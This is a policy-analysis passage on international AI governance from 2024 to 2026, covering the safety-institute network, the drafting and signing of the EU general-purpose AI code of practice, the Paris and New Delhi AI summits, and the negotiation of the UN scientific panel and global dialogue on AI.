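Brookings pointed out that the climate changes slowly enough for an assessment to stay useful for years, while a report on frontier models may be out of date within months. Some of the facts also remain unsettled. The World Internet Conference's report still describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood. Governments that agree on the facts can still disagree on policy. For example, two governments can accept the same estimate of how much a model helps someone make a pathogen but disagree about whether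 its developer may release it, because one values the model's benefits more highly or trusts its safeguards.

### The network of safety institutes

The ten governments and the EU proposed an international network of AI safety research institutes in their Seoul statement of intent. Members would share information about models, monitor incidents and develop tests together. Brookings counted seven countries with institutes by autumn 2024: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American government invited the institutes to a first joint meeting in San Francisco that November.

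This small group differs from the leaders' caucus. Its members are mostly scientists and engineers, and they are not regulators. They can run the same test on the same model, find out why their results differ and improve the method, without first agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. This joint testing has become the network's main work. A country with little computing power can contribute by, for example, checking whether a model's safeguards work in its language.

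In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network's new name describes its technical work fairly well, and may have made it easier for a more sceptical American administration to stay.

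Britain put £100 million into its AI safety institute, far more than the United States or the EU gave theirs, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The money gave the institute expertise and a leading role in the network. Access to models, however, depends on the developers and their home state rather than on funding, as became clear when the United States later blocked the British institute from getting early access.

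## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, 2024–2025

The European Union can require by law what governments at the Seoul summit could only ask companies to promise. Its 27 member states and the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in only a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which the companies subject to the Act helped to draft.

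Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a presumption of conformity, but the preamble to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) does not treat adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

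### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

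The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and about four weeks, over Christmas, for the second. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

The code was a chair's text throughout. Participants could comment on it, but the experts drafting it did not need their consensus and never put it to a vote. An objection therefore mattered only if it persuaded the experts or came from someone who could make the code fail, as the large developers could by refusing to sign. The code also drew on these developers' existing practice from the start, since the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the Seoul company commitments among its sources.

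### A caucus with the drafters in the room

Companies that provide general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first held three weeks before the first draft appeared. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

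The other 350 or so organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. The investigators' sources also say the organisers promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but did not.

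In these workshops the companies could explain an objection directly to the people writing the text and hear their response, whereas a caucus usually meets without the chair and has to persuade the chair afterwards. Other participants found it hard to form a caucus at all. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down names from her screen and looked them up later to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible.

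The gap seems to have widened towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) report in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, but the article is a polemic and does not document the meetings.

### What changed between the drafts

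The chairs explained many of their changes in notes to the second draft, so this negotiation is easier to follow than the one before Bletchley. Five changes, most of them in the safety provisions, show how much can be learned from the evidence.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Evidence of who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | November 2024: "sufficient independent expert testing" | December 2024: only in specified cases | The chairs cite providers' objections |
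| Safety report on each model | November 2024: before the release decision | December 2024: by the time of release | The chairs cite providers' objections |
| Near misses | November 2024: companies report them | December 2024: companies are "encouraged" to report them | The chairs cite an inconsistency in the first draft |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | December 2024: on the mandatory list of risks | March 2025: optional | Google and Microsoft had asked for this |
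| Performance indicators | December 2024: many examples | March 2025: none | Only general complaints about prescriptive rules |

The link to the companies is clearest in the rules on outside testing. According to the chairs' notes, providers feared that mandatory tests would become a system of prior approval and thought there were too few qualified assessors. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs kept the requirement but limited it to certain cases. A company that had searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

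Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received a developer's safety report before the decision to release a model. The second draft allowed the report to arrive on the day of release. The office would then have had no time to react, even if the report showed that an outside team had found the model gave novices real help with a dangerous pathogen and that the developer disagreed. The chairs encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier but did not require it. Providers still did not get everything they wanted. Some respondents had wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, but independent evaluators have a key role in the final code, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

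The list of risks is harder to interpret. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code names only four, omitting automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated AI research as a capability that may cause a risk, and the chairs explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves. There is no sign that a company asked for this change.

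Google and Microsoft submitted papers to EU governments arguing, in identical wording, that addressing discrimination should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. This suggests that lobbying influenced the change, but the chairs also had their own reason. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, they argued that developers don't know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for violations of rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. A chair who read the Act that way would have made the same change without any lobbying. The minutes of the provider workshops might show whether lobbying mattered, but the other participants never received them.

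The change, whoever prompted it, brought the code closer to what leading developers already did. Their safety frameworks mostly covered weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, which closely match three of the code's four risks.

The earlier performance indicators were quite specific. One would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains no indicators; according to its introduction, the chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, called that draft's rules overly prescriptive. These complaints are too broad to link to the removal of the indicators in particular.

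Outsiders had some effect too. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text that legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected to the third draft by quoting a finding from Bengio's own scientific report that biased outputs and privacy violations were already well established. The final code then added a second step. Besides assessing the four named risks, companies must list other risks that their model could pose, using a broad set of factors.

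*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that the four named risks hardly touch on fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thought he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights. He also said the providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

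### Privileged access or necessary knowledge

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that large technology companies used structural advantages to weaken the code. It adds that the consultancies hired to support the AI Office had business ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, had won a Microsoft partner award. According to the group's sources, the consultants managed meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters. An expert on conflicts of interest told the group that such ties were legal but could be politically problematic. The group relies heavily on anonymous sources, so its evidence is strongest where it quotes the companies' own papers.

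The usual defence of involving developers is that nobody can write workable rules for frontier models without them. A change between the first and second drafts is a good example. The first draft required a company's safety report to match the documents it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned of a side effect that an outsider could easily have missed. Legal departments might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it, which would have made the companies less likely to find problems. In the second draft, the chairs dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind each decision instead.

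The chairs did not accept every objection. They kept the rule requiring companies to estimate the computing power for a training run, despite the complaint that this would be an extra burden. They answered that companies were unlikely to start such expensive runs without an estimate.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", which was true by number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

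The need for technical knowledge is a good reason to consult developers, probably separately, since they will not discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors and a thousand strangers. But the AI Office could have circulated edited minutes and held the civil society workshop before the third draft. Expertise also does not explain every request. Whether discrimination belongs on the mandatory list depends largely on how to read the law and whom to hold responsible, and a civil rights lawyer knows at least as much about that as an engineer.

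### Who signed, and who did not

The companies' main leverage was the threat not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission created much of this leverage by judging the code's success by whether large American companies signed it. The Commission could instead have adopted the code without their signatures and made it the official measure of compliance with the Act. But that would have meant a confrontation with the American government. It had threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies, and in April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025).

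Most of the leading developers eventually signed. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that had signed in Seoul, is not on the list. Google's Kent Walker said his company would sign but warned that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Chatham House thinks many companies signed despite their protests because they did not want to risk breaking the law or damaging their reputation.

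xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission gives no reason for this choice. It does fit the wider pattern of objections, since insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted the copyright measures far more than outside evaluation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. Chatham House reported his argument that the code went too far and would "throttle" work on frontier models in Europe. Nemitz and Oueslati date the refusal to February 2025, five months before the final version, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist had first asked for significant changes. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right, the concessions in later drafts were unlikely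 to win Meta over.

Meta is large enough to defeat a voluntary agreement that needs nearly all the leading developers by refusing to join. But it must still obey the AI Act if it offers a covered model in the EU, so its refusal to sign the code changes only how it must prove compliance.

### What signing is worth since August 2026

For the first year, the Act's duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

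To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose following the code costs a company 10 a year and its own method of compliance costs 6. Without enforcement, the company saves 4 by not signing. Now suppose the AI Office can impose penalties and corrections worth 40, with a 20% chance that it finds the company's own method inadequate and a 5% chance that it faults a signatory. The expected cost is then 14 without the code and 12 with it, so signing is cheaper.

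The real probabilities are unknown, but several of the Commission's actions point in this direction. It promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission also announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. Nemitz and Oueslati add that a non-signatory must show its own methods are as effective as the code's, which takes considerable work.

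On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the office now expects providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If even companies that refused to sign have to measure themselves against the code, its wording matters almost as much to them as to the signatories.

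Signatories also keep some influence over what the code means in practice. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently, and there is still a lot to settle. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Meta avoided endorsing rules it disliked by refusing to sign, but it probably also gave up a place in the group that helps interpret them.

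## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–2026

While the EU code was still being drafted, governments and companies met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the third summit in the series, co-chaired by France and India. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by then, and ministers had hoped to have proposals on where the risks of frontier models become severe. The Paris statement did little about either, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration, but it contained even fewer obligations.

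### How the Paris statement took shape

In an early draft of the Paris summit statement, participants committed themselves to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final version they only "note" those promises. Hersey (2025) compared the two versions for the news service MLex in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, and reports that the drafters also removed a mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

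The draft dated 30 January, which Transformer published in *Leaked* the week before the summit, no longer contained the monitoring clause. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought that signing a text like this would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

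Public criticism of the leaked draft changed the text very little. The version EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same paragraph on safety. It differs mainly in one sentence on governance and in a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. The larger cuts probably came earlier. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that the organisers had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They had also given the United Nations more prominence and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, less.

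The EU's 27 member states approved the text before the summit opened. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), they began a written vote on 5 February, extended it twice and finished on the evening of the 6th, with every delegation in favour. Italy added only that it knew too little about a planned platform for "public interest AI" to decide whether to join. If France had then changed the text substantially to satisfy the UK or the US, it would probably have had to ask the other 26 governments to approve it again, with four days left before the summit.

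### Safety and the Seoul promises in Paris

In the statement, participants "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They do not mention thresholds for severe risk or set a new date for the proposals the Seoul ministers had wanted. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around Paris rather than at the summit itself, in sessions that participating organisations had hastily arranged. The summit's organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told the report's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages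 in translation.

Without the monitoring clause, the companies' deadline lost much of its force. If governments had kept the clause, someone would have had to list the companies that missed the deadline, of which there were at least eight, and perhaps ask them why. Instead, outside researchers such as METR did this tracking. They can publish a list but can't require the companies to explain the delay.

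### Why two governments refused and China signed

About 60 countries signed the statement. The American government refused to sign and, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, declined to give its reasons. Vice-President JD Vance came closest to explaining the refusal in his speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

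The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports more specifically that the American delegation opposed references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The objections on the environment and the UN are consistent with the text. Participants put sustainability in the title, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. The objection on existential risk is puzzling, since neither the draft of 30 January nor the one of 7 February mentions it. The Americans may have had the reference removed from an older draft, or the think tank may have confused the text with the discussion around it.

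A government spokesperson explained that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security. In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), was still giving the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

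Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the text. UKAI, a British trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The government was right that the statement contained almost nothing on security. But according to the footnote about civil uses, previous summits had the same limit, including the one Britain hosted.

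CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the British and American governments refused for very different reasons, which made it hard for the host to satisfy both. More clarity on global governance might have satisfied London, but it would probably have made the text even less acceptable to Washington.

Beijing's motives for signing the Paris statement have to be inferred mostly from its text. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing expressed a willingness to share China's achievements in AI, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. The summit statement suited that message because it favoured help for developing countries and open models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. It also listed the World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai each year, among the next milestones. It did not repeat the language on outside evaluation in the Seoul ministers'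 statement, which China had not signed, and China could sign the Paris text without accepting any new duties for its developers.

### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. The declaration was expected on Friday but appeared late on Saturday, by which time the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the first count at 86 countries and two international organisations. More joined over the following days. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

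The last-minute delay seems to have had little to do with the wording. EU governments received a "revised" draft on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and the final text differs from it only in small corrections of language. If the drafters weakened the declaration to win support, they did so before that date, and "revised" implies at least one earlier version.

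Unlike the Paris text, the New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations or human rights, or use the words "risk" or "safe". It recognises AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but the remedy it proposes is efficiency. Of the three things the American delegation reportedly objected to in Paris, two are therefore absent and the third remains in a milder form. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and presumably knew of these objections. The new text also refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to respect for national sovereignty, both easy for Washington to accept.

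Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing the Paris text, which it considered too thin on security and global governance. In New Delhi, participants agreed only that it "remains important" to deepen understanding of AI's "potential security aspects", and they said less about global governance than in Paris. By Britain's own reasoning, it had no better grounds for accepting the second text. Its standards may have changed in a year, or the United States' new support may have mattered more than London admitted.

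### What developers promised in New Delhi

Developers again made promises separately from governments, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes these commitments alongside the declaration. The companies promised to share aggregated, anonymised findings on how people use AI, which should help governments study its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultures.

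Both New Delhi commitments are useful to a country like India, with many languages and a large young workforce. They are also much less demanding than the Seoul promise to hold back a model that remains too dangerous, because a company can fulfil both without ever delaying a release.

### Counting duties, deadlines and risks

The table compares the two summits by counting what governments agreed to. A specific duty is a future action that an outsider could later check, so starting a named body counts but "continue the work on AI transparency" does not. A risk counts only if the text expressly calls it one. The Paris figures use the 7 February version of the text.

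| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | 2 (start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel) | 0 |
| Deadlines | 0 | 0 |
| Dangers called risks | 1 (to the integrity of information) | 0 |
| Uses of the word "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |
| United States | Refused | Endorsed |
| Britain | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Endorsed |

Governments had already accepted the two Paris duties in the UN's Global Digital Compact. Instead of duties, the New Delhi declaration lists nine platforms, playbooks and sets of principles, which participants "recognise" or "take note" of. One is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a government with few testers of its own, but no one has to contribute to it.

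The Bletchley Declaration names at least four dangers from frontier AI: deliberate misuse, loss of control, and harm through cybersecurity and biotechnology. But it too was weak on duties, since its undertaking to build "risk-based policies" is too general to count as one here. Between 2023 and 2026, governments therefore went much further in naming dangers than in binding themselves.

The number of risks in each text depends somewhat on the counting rule. If anything presented as a problem counts as a risk, the Paris text still has more, with about five, including market concentration and energy use, compared with two or three in the New Delhi text. Neither text mentions biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

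The New Delhi list covers far more of the world's AI computing power than the Paris list. It includes the United States and China, which together hold 82% by Epoch's estimate, whereas the Paris signatories, without the United States, could hold at most 28%. But coverage is valuable only when the parties have agreed to do something. If governments had promised in Paris to report serious incidents, the American refusal to sign would have left most of the incidents worth reporting outside the agreement. They made no such promise, so the refusal did little direct damage.

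The American refusal to sign in Paris probably had a larger effect indirectly than directly. France got weak wording and still no American signature, so India, as the next host, had good reason to find out early what the United States would accept. A major contributor that refuses to sign at one summit can influence the first draft at the next, even if nobody negotiates with it in between.

### The AI100 verdict

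AI100, a long-running Stanford-based project on AI's effects on society, published its first general report in five years on 10 November 2026. The report finds that international talks on AI safety have brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, a Russian newspaper article that relays coverage in Japan's *Yomiuri*. It describes summits, treaties and declarations as fragmented, and says the resulting documents have neither legal force nor any effect as norms. It adds that attention has moved from safety to economic gain, and that the United States and China treat AI as a contest they must win. It concludes that rules are possible only if those two countries cooperate.

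The count of duties supports this claim for the governments' declarations, but it is too sweeping for the company promises from Seoul, which were a source for the EU code. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. At least one summit text has therefore influenced how companies can comply with a binding law, though only through EU legislation. The claim about the United States and China fits the compute figures, but the New Delhi summit suggests that getting both countries to agree is not enough, because they can agree on a text without substance.

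### What the host decides

The summits have no permanent secretariat, fixed membership or agreed way of choosing a host. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and these choices tend to reflect its own interests. Britain wanted a meeting about frontier risks. France added tracks on work, innovation and culture. CSIS thinks this made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest in its AI industry. The French government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. India organised its summit around seven themes of development and access, and Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

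Tallberg's opportunistic chair would behave in much this way. A host pays for the summit and wants something to show for it at home, and an investment announcement is easier to explain to voters than a paragraph on thresholds. The same freedom has advantages, since presidents and prime ministers put more effort into an event they can shape, but it makes continuity between summits harder to maintain. Seoul's ministers set a task for the Paris summit but had no means of making the French organisers take it up.

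### A separate track for countries with advanced AI

Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tracks as a way round this problem. The first would deal only with the governance of the most capable systems. States would qualify on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. The tentative list includes the EU and 15 countries, among them the United States, China, Britain, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second track, open to many more countries, would discuss AI in the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

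The first group would control much of the series. Its members would choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. A committee of members would keep a multi-year plan so that tasks such as the Seoul thresholds would continue when the host changed. If governments wanted a political declaration, the effort under the proposal would be concentrated on the first track.

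A smaller group would have fewer positions to reconcile. A group of 16 has 120 pairs of members, while the 92 countries and organisations on the New Delhi list form 4,186 pairs. Two tracks might also have helped in Paris, where there were objections to environmental language and a UN role. The United States could have left those subjects to the second track and signed only a text on advanced AI.

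But the Paris summit is also evidence against a meeting devoted to safety. If Vance did not want to discuss safety at all, such a meeting would have suited him even less. The proposal would fix an overloaded agenda, but it can't make a government that holds most of the compute willing to discuss safety.

A second difficulty is whether to include China. The organisers at Bletchley limited the testing session to like-minded countries, which excluded it. Velasco and colleagues would select members by capability, which would bring China in. Including China is sensible for a text on shared limits or incident reporting, but exchanging details of a model's weaknesses would probably require another, smaller meeting.

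Countries outside the first track would have good grounds to object. The tentative list includes no African or Latin American country, leaving out Brazil and also Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes. The proposal calls for hosting to rotate between regions, but only first-track countries could bid, so neither Africa nor Latin America could host under this list. The criteria favor countries that already have advanced AI, although an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack could harm people anywhere. The members who later review the criteria would also be the ones who benefit from them.

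The paper acknowledges that the group risks seeming exclusive and calls for ways to bring in the concerns of poorer countries. Its main defence is that these countries already have a voice on wider AI questions in global institutions. This is a weak answer for a government concerned with the frontier itself, since the paper also argues that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems. A few seats for elected regional representatives would partly meet the objection without making the group much larger.

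Companies would gain more from the plan than most states would. Two of the brief's 30 authors work for Google DeepMind, though the brief states that not every author agrees with every recommendation. As observers, companies would have no vote, but they would sit in a small group working on the governance of their own products. They would hear each proposal early and could tell the drafters which ones they would carry out. A country in the second track would have no comparable chance.

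Governments have not adopted the two-track plan. Switzerland has offered to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The plan would not allow this, because Switzerland is not on its first-track list. As host, the Swiss government would be free to decide whether the Seoul promises return to the agenda, as the French and Indian governments were at their summits.

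## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, 2024–2026

The only specific commitments in the Paris statement were to start a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. All 193 member states have a seat and one vote in the Assembly, so no host country can choose which states take part. Six months later, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2.

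### How Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations

An expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 recommended both the panel and the dialogue, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments committed to creating them but left open who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and what the dialogue should produce.

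In November 2024 the Assembly's president gave this task to the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Co-facilitators act as chairs who consult delegations, write the drafts and decide when to close the negotiations. Costa Rica belongs to the Group of 77 (G77), the caucus of developing countries, which now has more than 130 members, and Spain belongs to the EU, so each caucus had a member as co-facilitator.

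The pre-negotiation was short. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists two consultations with states and one with companies and civil society before the co-facilitators issued a paper of "elements" on 28 February 2025. States discussed that paper on 14 March and received a complete first draft, the "zero draft", five days later, so the co-facilitators had probably written much of it before the discussion.

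The two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), also favoured caucuses by giving groups priority on the speakers' list and five minutes each, while a state speaking for itself got three. Caucuses made the bargaining much simpler. The full membership forms 18,528 pairs of states, but if the G77 and the EU each speak with one voice, about 35 parties remain, forming roughly 600 pairs. Kenya negotiated for the developing countries throughout the eight months, according to the statement that Iraq read out for the Group of 77 (2025) at the end. Each member then depended on the concessions its negotiator made, as with the coalition coordinators at the WTO.

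### Six versions of one resolution

Delegations went through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times. The first two rows below follow summaries by CADE, a civil society project, in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The next three rows follow the texts of the United Nations' second, third and fourth revisions (all 2025), each titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The last row is the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

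| Version, 2025 | Who chooses the panel | Capacity-building | Planned result, besides a co-chairs' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, Assembly elects 40 advisers | Sharing information on programmes | None |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states, appoints 40 members | Sharing information and identifying gaps | A declaration by the Assembly |
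| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40, considering states' nominations | Two words: "capacity gaps" | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same without "closed", and at most two members per nationality | Access to AI applications and high-performance computing | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | No mention of states' nominations; at most two members per affiliation | Same as revision 3 | A negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by companies and others |
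| Resolution, 26 August | States' nominations return; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Same as revision 3 | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The limit to civilian uses also broadened from draft to draft. In the second revision it appeared only in a description of the Compact. In the third it applied to the resolution, and in the fourth to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The panel can therefore assess how a model might help a criminal group attack a power grid, but not how an army might use the same model to do so. The drafts do not show who asked for this limit, but it suited every state that uses AI in its armed forces.

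These changes are large compared with those in the ozone talks, where the main terms barely changed after a small group had drafted them. On 4 June, the co-facilitators announced that they meant to start a silence procedure soon after the second revision (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025), but they needed two more drafts first. They sent out the fourth revision on 17 July as the "final draft". In the accompanying letter, they gave states until 1 p.m. the next day, a Friday, to object (8 p.m. in Nairobi) (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

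Someone almost certainly did object, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) links to a fifth revision dated 1 August. The changes after July suggest objections from more than one side. States regained the right to have their nominations considered, a G77 priority. But a round of consultations replaced the negotiated declaration, although the G77 had also asked for "a clear outcome". The short deadline evidently did not stop states from objecting, perhaps because caucuses can share the work of reading a draft.

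### What each side got

The G77 obtained a detailed clause on capacity-building, a say in nominations and a promise of balanced geographic representation, but no new money. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and anything more depends on voluntary contributions. Governments without their own data centres therefore secured a standing place on the agenda for their lack of computing power, but no funds to buy it. Continuity, another of the group's priorities, is not assured either, because the Assembly can reconsider both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

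The G77 had enough members to win a vote on almost any version of the text, but it accepted a weaker one by consensus. This was probably because Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a body that rich countries had voted against would have found it harder to raise voluntary funds.

The EU wanted an independent panel and a dialogue open to more than governments, and it got most of this. Members serve in a personal capacity. One June draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and a later June draft required it. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. During the talks, Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, liked the separate appointments committee in the first revision but called the second revision a clear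 regression.

China negotiated alongside the G77, which speaks formally for "the Group of 77 and China", so it shared the group's gains without having to lead. The cap of two panel members per nationality restricts China and the United States most, since they have the most AI researchers to choose from.
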